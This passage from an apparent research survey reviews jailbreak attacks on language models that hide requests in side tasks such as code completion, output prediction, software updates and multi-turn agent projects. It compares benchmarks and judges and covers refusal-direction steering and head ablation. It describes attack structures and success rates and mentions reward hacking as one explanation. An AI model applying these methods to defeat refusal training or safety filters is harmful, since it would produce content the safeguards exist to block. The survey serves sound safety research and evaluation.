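The score for a set of prompts is the dot product $\mu\cdot v$ of its average activation $\mu$ with this direction $v$. Refused prompts had positive scores that grew in later layers. Successful prompts scored close to harmless code. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with 27 refused prompts.

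They also tested whether changing the activations would change the outcome. They computed a second direction, from the successful prompts to the refused ones, and added it to the activations while the model processed successful prompts. The model then refused more of them, especially when the change was near layer 16. Steering could also make the model complete the harmful code for prompts it had originally refused. So something in the activations influences refusal and isn't merely correlated with it.

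Liang and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't recognize the harmful intent in the successful prompts. Their results are consistent with diversion but don't establish it. They took the activations just before the model started its reply and sorted the harmful prompts by whether the model refused. The direction may therefore represent a coming refusal, and the model could have recognized the harm without preparing to refuse. Separating recognition from refusal requires a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the model's response, which researchers try to find in later experiments on refusal directions.

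DeepSeek-R1 wrote a different program for each request, so the successful programs may have used milder wording or concerned less obviously harmful subjects. Either difference would also place them nearer to harmless code. The refused prompts were code too, so the tested model evidently can refuse harmful requests in this format, and any gap in its refusal training covers only some code.

### Predicting what a program prints

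Predicting a program's output is a different task from completing the program. Liu and colleagues had little success with jailbreaks based on prediction in 2023, mainly because ChatGPT tended to explain the code and miss the question, but BreakFun had much more success with them.

The BreakFun prompt includes a program that defines a structure with named fields, and asks what the program would output. To give a plausible answer, the model has to invent a value for each field. In the library example, the prompt might define a record for a novel with fields for the title, the setting and the final scene, then ask for the complete record for *Jane Eyre*. The model would reveal the ending when it filled in the last field.

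Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas tested this on 13 models and ten categories of harm. A response counted as a success only if the model neither refused nor substituted a harmless task, and gave details specific enough to act on. Three people checked the classification of every response. The average success rate was 89%. It was about 98% on open-weight models that the researchers ran locally and 78% on models they used through an API. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant, with a success rate of 25%.

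BreakFun states the request in plain English inside the program, so a code task can work without disguising the request. BreakFun also did well on small models that had struggled with CodeAttack. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 89% of requests, while the best form of CodeAttack succeeded on 34%. This is probably because BreakFun requires no decoding, although the two prompts also differ in other ways.

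#### Which parts matter

The researchers removed or changed one part of the prompt at a time on three open-weight models:

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 94% |
| Without the innocent introduction | 86% |
| General-purpose structure for every category | 74% |
| Without the step-by-step instructions | 72% |
| Field names replaced with neutral ones | 66% |
| Without the structure | 35% |

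The structure has the largest effect. Removing the structure leaves no fields to fill in, which is close to removing the side task while keeping the rest of the prompt. This test is therefore better evidence about a side task than the collected prompts are.

But some attempts failed without a refusal. With neutral field names, the models often filled in the structure with harmless content. They seem to use the names to infer what kind of information belongs there, so part of the drop from 94% to 66% comes from the models not recognizing what was being requested. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas call the step-by-step instructions a distraction, but the instructions also require a complete example, and removing that requirement could make the responses too vague to count as successful attacks.

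#### Can the models recognize these requests?

The researchers also asked three models to judge whether BreakFun prompts were harmful. The models flagged between 50% and 70% of the prompts when given an ordinary safety instruction, and between 87% and 100% when they first had to copy out all the readable text and assess each piece separately. This supports a version of diversion, because the structure made the harm harder to detect even for a model told to check for it.

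Diversion probably isn't the whole explanation. As a judge, Gemma 3 12B flagged 70% of the prompts as harmful, but as a target it complied with 97% of the requests. If both tests used the same prompts, the model complied with at least two-thirds of them despite flagging them as a judge. It may check for harm only when that is its task. Competing objectives could also explain the difference, since a judge can flag a prompt without leaving another task unfinished.

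### When the prohibited output is code

Ouyang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, studied requests for malicious programs. Their attack, CodeJailbreaker, presents the request as an update to existing software. The explicit instruction is to write the code as it would look after the update. The harmful part is in the commit message, a programmer's short note explaining a change.

The tests used 182 requests from RMCBench, a malicious-code benchmark, and compared the attack with the plain request, both alone and inside a popular jailbreak template. DeepSeek-V3 graded the responses. The main success rate counts any response that doesn't refuse and is relevant to the request. A stricter measure requires the code to match the malicious function described in the request.

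| Model | Plain request | With a jailbreak template | CodeJailbreaker | CodeJailbreaker, strict measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 91% | 93% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 36% | 23% | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen-Plus | 34% | 85% | 91% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 48% | 82% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 73% | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 50% | 12% | 45% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 37% | 10% | 68% | 51% |
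| Average | 49.37% | 52.20% | 79.12% | 64.76% |

The plain requests already worked about half the time, whereas plain AdvBench requests never worked on GPT-4 or Claude 2 in Ren and colleagues' smaller test. The models may have had less training in refusing malicious code, or the requests may have seemed more legitimate because security work uses some of the same techniques. CodeJailbreaker added about 30 percentage points to this high starting rate, but it also assigned the model the role of a software maintainer, so the update task may not account for the whole increase.

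The attack worked less well on the two models that specialize in code. On CodeLlama-13B, it was slightly less effective than a plain request. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that these models had special safety training for such requests. That doesn't fit well with CodeLlama's 50% on plain requests, which is close to the average for the general models. A simpler explanation is that these small models had trouble with the more complicated prompt. The two code models produced 97 functions with no working content, compared with 16 from the five general models combined.

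These results also complicate CodeAttack's conclusion that further training on code makes a model more vulnerable. CodeLlama-70B was very vulnerable to requests for prohibited prose in a simple code wrapper, while the much smaller CodeLlama-13B resisted a complicated request for malicious code. The two studies differ in model size, prompt and type of output, so the effect of that training remains unclear.

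Ouyang and colleagues also gave the models the first line of a function and asked for the rest. On 36 such requests, the plain versions succeeded 75% of the time on average and the CodeJailbreaker versions 92%. These requests differ from the 182 in the main test, so their content may explain the plain versions' higher success rate. An unfinished function may also encourage compliance in the same way as a half-finished study-guide entry.

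### Assistants in code editors

The studies so far tested models directly. By contrast, a code editor's assistant may receive the contents of the user's files, and its specific job is to continue or change them.

In *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the completion features of GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q. They wrote 80 prohibited questions into code in various ways and ran each test five times. The answers they sought were mostly prose inside the code, so the study tested code as a wrapper for prohibited questions.

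Cheng and colleagues' simplest attack put the question into the code and added a neutral word or two to begin the answer. It worked 99.4% of the time on Copilot and 46.3% on Amazon Q. Without those opening words, which prompted the tool to continue with an answer, success fell to 7.5% on Copilot and 5% on Amazon Q. The tools then usually produced ordinary code rather than refusing.

This resembles a prefill, because a completion tool continues from the user's cursor and the user can write the start of the answer before it. If the text stops partway through a sentence about the last chapter, there is no obvious place for a refusal.

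More elaborate code weakened the attack on the completion tools. When Cheng and colleagues divided the question among several parts of the program, the attack's success rate fell to 41.3% on Copilot and 22.3% on Amazon Q. On GPT-4o, it rose slightly, from 36.5% to 41.3%. CodeAttack showed a similar pattern, in which a complicated form worked better on stronger models and worse on weaker ones.

Copilot used a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's Codex at the time, so these rates don't describe the current product. Other assistants have also shown weak safeguards. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) tested Cursor and Codeium with 810 requests to run risky code, without a jailbreak. Both assistants carried out the requests more often and refused them less often than two research agents did.

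#### Copilot in 2026

Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, tested Copilot again between April and June 2026, using a different experiment. They tested its coding agent, which can create files, run programs and work on a project over many turns, with two newer models from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) and two from Google (Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro).

Each model received 204 harmful requests, for a total of 816 cases under each condition. Asking directly in the chat succeeded in eight cases, about 1%. Putting the requests in a data file had the same result, and so did presenting them as code for the agent to fix in one step.

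An attack that used a longer coding project succeeded in all 816 cases. The researchers asked the agent to build a program for testing another model's safety, then to improve it over several turns. As part of that work, the agent wrote answers to the harmful requests as example data. In the library version, a reader might ask the agent to build a program that marks a quiz on novels, then ask for sample answers to improve its accuracy. One of those answers would give away the ending of *Jane Eyre*. Two experts confirmed that every response in the study was specific and usable and answered the request.

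The contrast with the one-step condition shows that something about the longer project matters, but doesn't identify which feature is responsible. The project added turns, a score to improve, harmless examples before the harmful ones, and encouraging feedback. It also gave the agent an apparently legitimate reason to handle harmful material, which a request to fix code may not provide. Kumar and Maple compare the failure to reward hacking, in which a system pursues a measured score at the expense of its real purpose, but their design doesn't test that explanation against the others.

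The 816 successes are also weaker evidence than 816 independent successes would be. The researchers describe starting a fresh session for each combination of model and condition, so one session may have covered all 204 requests to a model. An agent that had already written several prohibited answers in a session might have continued because of them. Running each request in its own session would show how often an agent complies without earlier prohibited answers in the session.

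## Other side tasks and how the tasks compare

Researchers have tested continuation and code more than any other side tasks. There is much less evidence on translating, summarizing, solving puzzles, unscrambling text, and answering a question buried among unrelated tasks. These side tasks also differ in what the model has to contribute.

### Summarizing and translating

In 2023, Fu and colleagues saw a weakness in tasks like summarizing or translating a harmful document, even though the model only transforms text the user supplied. The title of their paper, which the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) cites, calls summarization "weakly aligned" and an "in-context attack". Mismatched generalization could explain the weak alignment, because refusal training may contain many dangerous questions but few dangerous documents to summarize. The in-context attack is more worrying because a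 finished summary stays in the conversation, where it might make the model more willing to write new harmful text in its next reply.

In the large jailbreak benchmarks, "translation" instead means that the attacker translates the question and the model writes the answer, so a successful attack produces new content. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a Zulu version as one of 17 attacks on nine models. They used 160 questions, ten for each of 16 kinds of prohibited content, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses.

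Asking in Zulu instead of plain English raised the success rate from 44% to 79% on GPT-3.5 and from 38% to 76% on GPT-4. It made no difference on DeepSeek-V3 and lowered the rate from 47% to 1% on Google's PaLM 2. Chu and colleagues suggest that only the more capable models can process such languages well. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with Base64.

Some of this method's apparent successes may not have produced useful answers. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for questions in Scots Gaelic on GPT-4. The original report had shown the beginning of a reply that appeared to give dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues ran the attack, the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

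### Unscrambling, puzzles and distractors

In a word-recovery task, the user disguises the request, and the model must recover it and then write the whole answer. FlipAttack reverses the text. DrAttack breaks the request into parts, swaps in harmless-looking synonyms and has the model put the request back together. The stack version of CodeAttack does something similar inside a program.

Hiding the words of a question should help most with subjects where a model reacts strongly to particular phrases. Chu and colleagues found one such case on Llama 3.1. Their most successful attack overall, which leaves the original question in the prompt, did worse on terrorism questions than translating them into Zulu. They suspect the model has extra safeguards against certain English phrases. But the category has only ten questions, so a few responses could account for the difference.

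A logic or mathematics task restates the request as a problem to solve. Whether this produces new content depends on the problem, since a model might do the algebra correctly without describing anything harmful. Separate figures for such tasks are scarce. EquaCode did well in Liang and colleagues' tests, but it combines an equation with code, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of the equation.

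In Giarrusso and colleagues' exercise, students used the broad overload family of techniques, which includes mathematical problems and distractors, in 289 conversations with Minerva-7B, and 38 of those conversations (13.1%) succeeded. The rate was 15.1% for impersonation and fiction and 6.4% for conversations without any technique. With samples of this size, the two-point gap between overload and impersonation could easily be due to chance. The rates also depend on which goals the students pursued. Attempts to get round an arbitrary rule succeeded 48% of the time, far more often than attempts at other goals, so a family that students often used for that goal would look stronger than it is.

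A model given distractor tasks has to write the entire prohibited answer as well as the other tasks. A long list of tasks may leave less room for each answer, which matters if the judge scores answers on detail. The clearest figures are still from 2023, when distractors worked on almost half of the requests Wei and colleagues sent to GPT-4 and Claude.

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because the models, requests and judges differ. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on the same ten models with requests from HarmBench. Two of the attacks, CodeAttack and ReNeLLM, rely mainly on side tasks. ReNeLLM uses several kinds of task, including code.

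The table averages their results separately for the four models with the lowest overall success rates (o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max) and for the other six. It leaves out two attacks with low averages.

| Attack | Method | Other six models | Four most resistant models | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Rewriting plus a side task | 82% | 44% | 67% |
| ActorBreaker | Gradual approach over several turns | 71% | 47% | 61% |
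| LLM-Adaptive | Automated search for a compliant opening | 96% | 1% | 58% |
| CodeAttack | Code completion | 62% | 43% | 55% |
| GPTFuzzer | Mutations of known jailbreaks | 72% | 22% | 52% |
| PAIR | Repeated rewriting by a second model | 62% | 33% | 50% |
| PAP | Persuasion | 61% | 30% | 49% |
| FlipAttack | Reversed text | 52% | 26% | 42% |
| Multijail | Question in another language | 41% | 13% | 30% |
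| CipherChat | Question in a cipher | 34% | 18% | 27% |
| DrAttack | Question in parts | 33% | 14% | 26% |

LLM-Adaptive was by far the best attack on the six weaker models and nearly useless on the four more resistant ones. The side tasks lost much less of their effectiveness on the resistant models, where ReNeLLM and CodeAttack came second and third, close behind ActorBreaker. Developers may have trained these models more against automated searches and well-known prompts than against side tasks.

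The averages obscure large differences between models. ReNeLLM succeeded on 80% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but on none to Qwen2.5-Max, where CodeAttack succeeded on 70%. The zero looks more like the result of a filter that blocks ReNeLLM's prompts than of better refusal training. CodeAttack's success rate varied less, from 28% on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 80% on Qwen3-235B.

Xu and colleagues also tested prompts they had built on one model against three others. ReNeLLM's prompts worked 32% of the time and CodeAttack's 18%. Xu and colleagues suggest that models share a vulnerability to harmless-looking tasks. CodeAttack's result is weak evidence for this, because its prompts use a fixed template that doesn't depend on the model they were built on. The 18% only shows that these three models were harder to attack this way than the first.

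Side-task attacks also use relatively few tokens. On Llama 3 8B, CodeAttack used about 900 tokens per request and ReNeLLM about 5,700, compared with 74,000 for PAIR and 444,000 for LLM-Adaptive. Someone with a fixed token budget could therefore make about 80 CodeAttack attempts in place of one PAIR attack.

### The same attacks in another benchmark

Four of these attacks also appear in Chu and colleagues' benchmark, and three models appear in both studies. Each cell gives Chu and colleagues' figure first, then Xu and colleagues'.

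| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 100% / 95% | 88% / 97% | 100% / 99% |
| GPTFuzzer | 85% / 93% | 31% / 23% | 79% / 89% |
| PAIR | 62% / 68% | 46% / 37% | 92% / 54% |
| DrAttack | 80% / 27% | 35% / 16% | 74% / 50% |

LLM-Adaptive comes first on every model in both studies, but the order below it changes. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, DrAttack beats PAIR by 18 percentage points in one study and loses to it by 41 in the other. Reading only one of these studies could lead to a wrong conclusion about word-recovery tasks, or at least an overconfident one.

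The choice of questions probably explains part of the disagreement. Chu and colleagues assembled their questions from the usage policies of five companies, and the set includes many requests that models readily fulfill. In six of the 16 categories, including political activities and adult content, questions asked without an attack succeeded between 78% and 94% of the time. The attacks lowered the average success rate in those six categories from 85% to 67% but raised it in the other ten from 15% to 46%, so an overall average mixes two opposite effects.

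Attacks lower the rate in the permissive categories partly because some models refuse the jailbreak itself. AIM, a popular prompt from Jailbreak Chat, succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 but never on Llama 3, although 39% of the same questions worked on Llama 3 when Chu and colleagues asked them without a jailbreak.

### How many tries each task gets

Chu and colleagues allowed up to 50 changes per question for attacks that revise their prompts, but only a single prompt for fixed templates such as Base64 and Zulu. An attacker would use each method this way, but it makes the comparison unequal.

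One of Chu and colleagues' 17 attacks asks the plain question under 50 different settings for how the software picks each token, and succeeds if any of the 50 replies is harmful. On the five open-weight models where they could run it, it succeeded on 68% of questions, compared with about 40% for asking once. Only two of the other 16 attacks did better on those models. A side task that succeeds 60% of the time over many attempts may therefore work no better than asking the plain question repeatedly.

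Extra attempts don't help every task equally. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts with each attack for each of 12 questions and reported the spread of the results. If a fraction $p$ of the ten attempts succeeds, the standard deviation is

$$\beta=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is zero when all attempts succeed or all fail, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half succeed. ReNeLLM averaged 0.44 and was above zero for every question, so each question had both successful and failed attempts. CodeAttack averaged 0.06 and was zero for 10 of the 12 questions.

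Xu and colleagues describe CodeAttack as stable for this reason, but the score alone doesn't distinguish reliable success from reliable failure. It does show which attack benefits more from repeated attempts. If ReNeLLM's prompts succeed 30% of the time on some question, five independent attempts raise that to about 83%, while five CodeAttack prompts would usually give the same result as one. Allowing five attempts instead of one would therefore help ReNeLLM more than CodeAttack.

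### What an automated search finds

Researchers can train a model to search for new attacks and study what it finds, instead of comparing known ones. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for Gemma 4 31B. The reward was a judge's score of Gemma's replies.

The difficulty is that a well-trained target refuses nearly everything at first, which gives the attacking model nothing to learn from. So they began with an altered target that rarely refuses and restored its refusals in steps. If $W_0$ are the target's normal parameters and $\Delta W$ is the change that suppresses refusal, each stage uses

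$$W_k=W_0+\frac{k}{K}\,\Delta W$$

with $k$ falling from $K$ to 0. The attacking model advances when its average score is high enough, and the last stage uses the unmodified target.

The successful prompts relied on role play, in Liu and colleagues' sense, rather than on side tasks. Separate training runs produced similar strategies, in which the target plays a scientific expert, professor or tutor and the request is presented as part of teaching or coursework. In one run that the researchers followed closely, the prompts changed from openly adversarial scenarios to academic ones as the target became harder to jailbreak.

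That is only weak evidence against the idea that side tasks are the best available attack. The training penalised the attacking model for moving too far from its initial behaviour, which favours strategies it would have tried anyway. The requests all concerned hazardous substances, for which a chemistry course is an obvious pretext. The strategy was also unreliable. With the target's reasoning switched on, average success on the four hardest subjects ranged from under 1% to 34%.

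### Responses that neither refuse nor help

A side task can get rid of a refusal without getting an answer. Souly and colleagues built a judge, StrongREJECT, that tries to account for this. It asks a language model whether the response refuses, and how specific and convincing it is on a scale from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, it calculates

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

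A refusal scores zero, and so does a response that is neither specific nor convincing.

To test it, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and took the median rating as correct. The table compares several automated judges with the human ratings. The first column of figures shows how far, on average, each judge's scores were from the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

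| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Model asked whether the response refuses | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 rating of harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Judge from the PAIR attack | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rating scale | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

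Judges that look only for refusals give scores that are too high. They also tend to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order, with some of the less useful ones near the top, so subtracting a constant from every score can't correct a benchmark that uses such a judge.

#### Do jailbreaks make answers worse?

Souly and colleagues think the jailbreaks that best prevent refusal also tend to damage the answer. This is hard to test on an ordinary chat model because a bad result could come from unwillingness or inability, so they ran two experiments in which unwillingness wasn't an issue. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 prohibited requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model without refusal training. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and sent them to GPT-4o.

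In the two experiments, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals on three ordinary chat models tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin and lower exam scores from GPT-4o. The library assistant might likewise accept a question written in a difficult cipher and then describe the wrong novel.

However, they measured refusal by searching for refusal phrases, the method that did worst in their own comparison. A jailbreak that turns a model's output into nonsense will also remove phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it will seem good at preventing refusals. This may explain part of the correlation. The experiments show that many jailbreaks impair a model, but not that getting past refusal training causes the impairment.

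Some attacks avoided the trade-off. PAIR and PAP, which use ordinary language, were the most effective of the 37 jailbreaks on StrongREJECT's scale. Choosing the best of all the jailbreaks for each request gave an average score of at least 0.95 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, although this again allows many tries. The title of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* suggests that more capable models may also lose less of their capability.

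### How two judges can reverse a ranking

Suppose a researcher tries two side tasks on the library assistant 100 times each. One asks it to finish the study guide, and the other asks it to predict the output of the imaginary program. These are invented results:

| Assistant's response | Study guide | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 45 | 10 |
| Doesn't refuse, but gives no ending | 5 | 20 |
| Gives an invented ending | 0 | 40 |
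| Gives the real ending | 50 | 30 |

A judge that looks only for refusals gives the study guide 55% and the program 90%. A judge that accepts only the real ending of *Jane Eyre* gives the study guide 50% and the program 30%. Both judges score the same responses, so the choice of judge determines which task ranks higher.

The reversal happens because the first judge measures only how often the assistant doesn't refuse, while the real success rate also depends on how often those responses are useful. Multiplying the two rates gives $0.55\times0.91\approx0.50$ for the study guide and $0.90\times0.33\approx0.30$ for the program.

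Asking for detail may not solve the problem, because an invented ending can be both specific and convincing. A judge without knowledge of the novel might accept all 40 invented endings, which would give the program 70% and put it first again. Tasks that require a model to fill in every field or complete every line are especially prone to this problem, since the model has to write something plausible even if it lacks the correct answer. StrongREJECT's requests have answers that a person can check online within an hour, so a capable judge model has some chance of detecting invented ones.

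### How accurate judges are now

Judges have improved since the phrase searches of 2023, but researchers still use ones with different standards. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. Five of the six used the same language model, so most of the differences between the judges came from their procedures.

The second set is more relevant to side tasks. It contains 330 responses by GPT-4o mini to eight attacks, including CodeAttack and CodeChameleon, and excludes refusals. Human labelers marked only 73 of the responses as successes. A judge that checked only for refusals would have counted all 330 as successes.

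JADES, which splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human label 95.2% of the time, compared with 93.0% for StrongREJECT and 85.5% for JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict. The JailbreakBench judge's other reported scores imply that it counted about 85 responses as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its total number of successes looks almost right because these errors partly cancel. They would cancel less in a ranking of attacks if the false successes came mainly from one attack and the misses from another.

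JADES was also the most accurate on the first set of responses, but its developers had built that set. Mu notes that a judge and its dataset may share assumptions about what counts as a success. The second set came from the developers of a different judge, so JADES's lead there is more persuasive.

Chu and colleagues' judge did noticeably worse than the leading three on both sets. Under its criteria, a response must be relevant and add something to the prompt, but it passes if it offers any of the requested information or merely expresses willingness to provide it. This lenient standard may have raised the success rates in their benchmark, especially for attacks that produce partial answers.

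Xu and colleagues also compared judges. The success rate from a simple yes-or-no prompt differed from the human-judged rate by about 12 percentage points, and the rate from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, by about 8. A panel of several models came within half a point but used about 18 times as many tokens as Llama Guard. The usual mistakes were relying on openings such as "sure" and misclassifying harmful material in fiction, so scores for story-continuation tasks may be less reliable.

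Judges can disagree even when given strict instructions. When Burzyński and colleagues had other models regrade their results, pairs of judges agreed on 77.7% to 89.6% of the verdicts. The original judge gave the same verdict 92.9% of the time on a second run. The other judges also tended to score gpt-oss-120b's responses lower than gpt-oss-120b did.

### Rankings that hold up

A ranking is more credible if the gap is larger than the judge's likely error and appears in more than one study. By that standard, no study establishes which side task works best. Xu and colleagues found CodeAttack ahead of PAIR by about four percentage points, which is less than the error of some common judges, while Liang and colleagues found PAIR ahead by six.

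The same attack can give very different results on the same model. ReNeLLM succeeded on 76% of AdvBench requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash in the prefill study and on 27% of HarmBench requests in Xu and colleagues' study. The two studies used different requests and different judges, and Google may have changed the model or its filters in between.

Despite these differences, tasks that leave the request readable generally work better than those that only translate or encode it. In Xu and colleagues' tests on ten models, CodeAttack beat Multijail and CipherChat on nine models each and DrAttack on all ten. It averaged 25 points higher than Multijail. (Their table gives one CodeAttack figure per model, though some versions of CodeAttack also disguise the request.) In Chu and colleagues' benchmark of 17 attacks, Zulu, Base64, and a combination built around Base64 had the three lowest averages.

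The number of tries can't fully explain this, because CodeAttack is a fixed template too. A stricter judge would probably widen the gap, since Souly and colleagues found that unusual encodings often seem to make answers worse. But CodeChameleon, which puts an encrypted request inside a code task, averaged 85% in Liang and colleagues' tests. Encoding may work poorly by itself but help when added to a side task.

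A second pattern is that tasks requiring decoding work mainly on models capable enough to decode. Wei, Ren, Rafiei Oskooei, Chu and their colleagues all found this, using different encodings, models and judges. An average over models of very different ability is therefore a poor way to rank such tasks. For example, GPT-4 was among the models most vulnerable to prompts in Zulu and PaLM 2 was nearly immune, but PaLM 2 was not the safer model for prompts in English.

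It is still unclear whether side tasks work better than role play. Structured prompts ranked below role play in Yu and colleagues' collection, the two were about equal in Giarrusso and colleagues' exercise, and no category did better than wrappers in the MLCommons benchmark. These categories contain different prompts, so the results are hard to compare.

Being able to prefill the model's response can also matter more than the choice of task. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 models with 56 jailbreak techniques and found that prefilling raised the attack success rate by a factor of 3.4 on average. On one model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

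## Experiments inside the model

If the diversion explanation is right, a side task should weaken the model's representation of harm. Researchers can test this by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. But most experiments so far have used prefills, role play or automatically generated strings, so their results apply only indirectly to side tasks.

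### Reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one for the library assistant, a researcher would record its activations for many questions about endings and many about other things, then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about whether a question concerns an ending, though the assistant may not use that information when it refuses.

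A probe can also learn something narrower than its builder intended. Kwon trained one on requests from AdvBench and ordinary harmless instructions. It gave an average harm score of 0.97 out of 1 to AdvBench requests, but only 0.49 to unsafe requests with different phrasing. Harmless requests that sound dangerous scored 0.21, so the probe wasn't just detecting alarming words.

To find out what affects a model's behavior, researchers have to change something:

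- **Ablation** removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero. If the model then refuses less often, the component was contributing to refusal. If nothing changes, other components may have compensated.
- **Scaling** multiplies a component's output. Making it five times stronger shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does at normal strength.
- **Activation patching** runs the model on two prompts and copies some activations from one run into the other. If activations from the plain question make the assistant refuse to finish the study guide, they carried something that affects refusal.
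- **Steering** adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs.

All four need controls, because a large enough change to a model's activations can disrupt whatever it was doing. For example, Kwon patched the average activation for harmful prompts into the start of a prefilled reply, and the refusal rate returned to almost 100%. The average activation for harmless prompts worked just as well, which means the model fell back on refusing because the patch interrupted the continuation, not because it restored a missing harm signal.

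### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single pattern in the activations had a strong effect on whether chat models refused. To compute it, a researcher averages the activations for harmful requests that the model refuses, $\mu$, and for harmless requests, $\nu$, at one layer. The *refusal direction* is the difference, and steering adds a multiple of it to an activation $x$:

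$$r=\mu-\nu,\qquad x'=x+\alpha r$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the model more likely to refuse, even when a request is harmless, and a negative $\alpha$ makes it more likely to comply. In the library example, adding the direction might make the assistant refuse to say who wrote *Jane Eyre*.

A reasoning model is harder to control this way. When Yang and colleagues steered their distilled DeepSeek-R1 model away from refusal but left its original written reasoning in place, it complied with at most 43% of the requests it normally refused. Compliance rose to 70% when they removed the reasoning, and to 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. The original reasoning evidently helped maintain the refusal.

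Kwon also found that one direction didn't fully account for whether Qwen2.5-1.5B refused. With a weak prefill, the model refused 41 harmful requests and complied with 29, so the two groups could be compared. The best single direction ranked a refused request above an accepted one 73% of the time (chance is 50%), and a probe using all the activations at one layer did so about 85% of the time. The gap is imprecise because there were only 70 requests, and it didn't appear in SmolLM2, another small model.

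### Recognition and refusal

The refusal direction, like the direction in the CodeMimicry study, could represent harm, a coming refusal or both, because the refused requests are also the harmful ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the two separately. According to the summary of this result in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), harmfulness is represented at the tokens of the request and refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks weaken the representation of refusal without changing that of harmfulness.

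Zhao and colleagues separated recognition from refusal by asking the model a yes-or-no question about the request. In the library version, a researcher would ask the assistant whether a request seeks an ending. Recognizing such a request usually leads the assistant to decline, but here it should lead to a "yes", while a general tendency to decline would make "no" more likely. If a change to the activations reduces refusals but leaves these answers the same, it probably affects refusal and not recognition.

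*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a probe of the model's activations correctly classified the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. This is evidence against the idea that jailbreaks generally work by diverting the model's attention from harmful content, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the harm signal was strong enough to trigger a refusal.

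### Heads that favor refusal or continuation

Deng and colleagues looked for individual attention heads that influence whether Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuse. They compared two positions for their cue to continue, a short promise of a step-by-step answer. The models usually refused when the cue was inside the user's turn, but complied much more often when it came after that turn and acted as a prefill.

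The researchers used a form of patching to compare the two versions, one head at a time, on 100 requests. They scored each head by how much of the difference between the two predictions it accounted for:

$$\Delta=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{jailbreak}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{patched}})$$

A large $\Delta$ should mean that patching the head moves the prediction back towards the refusing version. This holds if the patch copies the head's output from the refusing run into the jailbreak run. But the paper describes the opposite swap, under which a head with no effect would get one of the highest scores. This is probably a mistake in the description, and the later tests check the selected heads directly.

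Most heads had little effect. Deng and colleagues removed each of the ten highest-scoring heads individually. They called a head a *safety head* if removing it raised the attack's success rate, and a *continuation head* if removing it lowered the rate. They then removed or amplified three heads of each kind in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 1,024 heads. The table shows how often the prefill succeeded on three sets of harmful requests.

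| Change to three heads | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26% | 58% |
| Safety heads removed | 34.0% | 38% | 75% |
| Safety heads five times stronger | 4.4% | 16% | 16% |
| Continuation heads removed | 11.2% | 20% | 44% |
| Continuation heads five times stronger | 64.2% | 63% | 92% |
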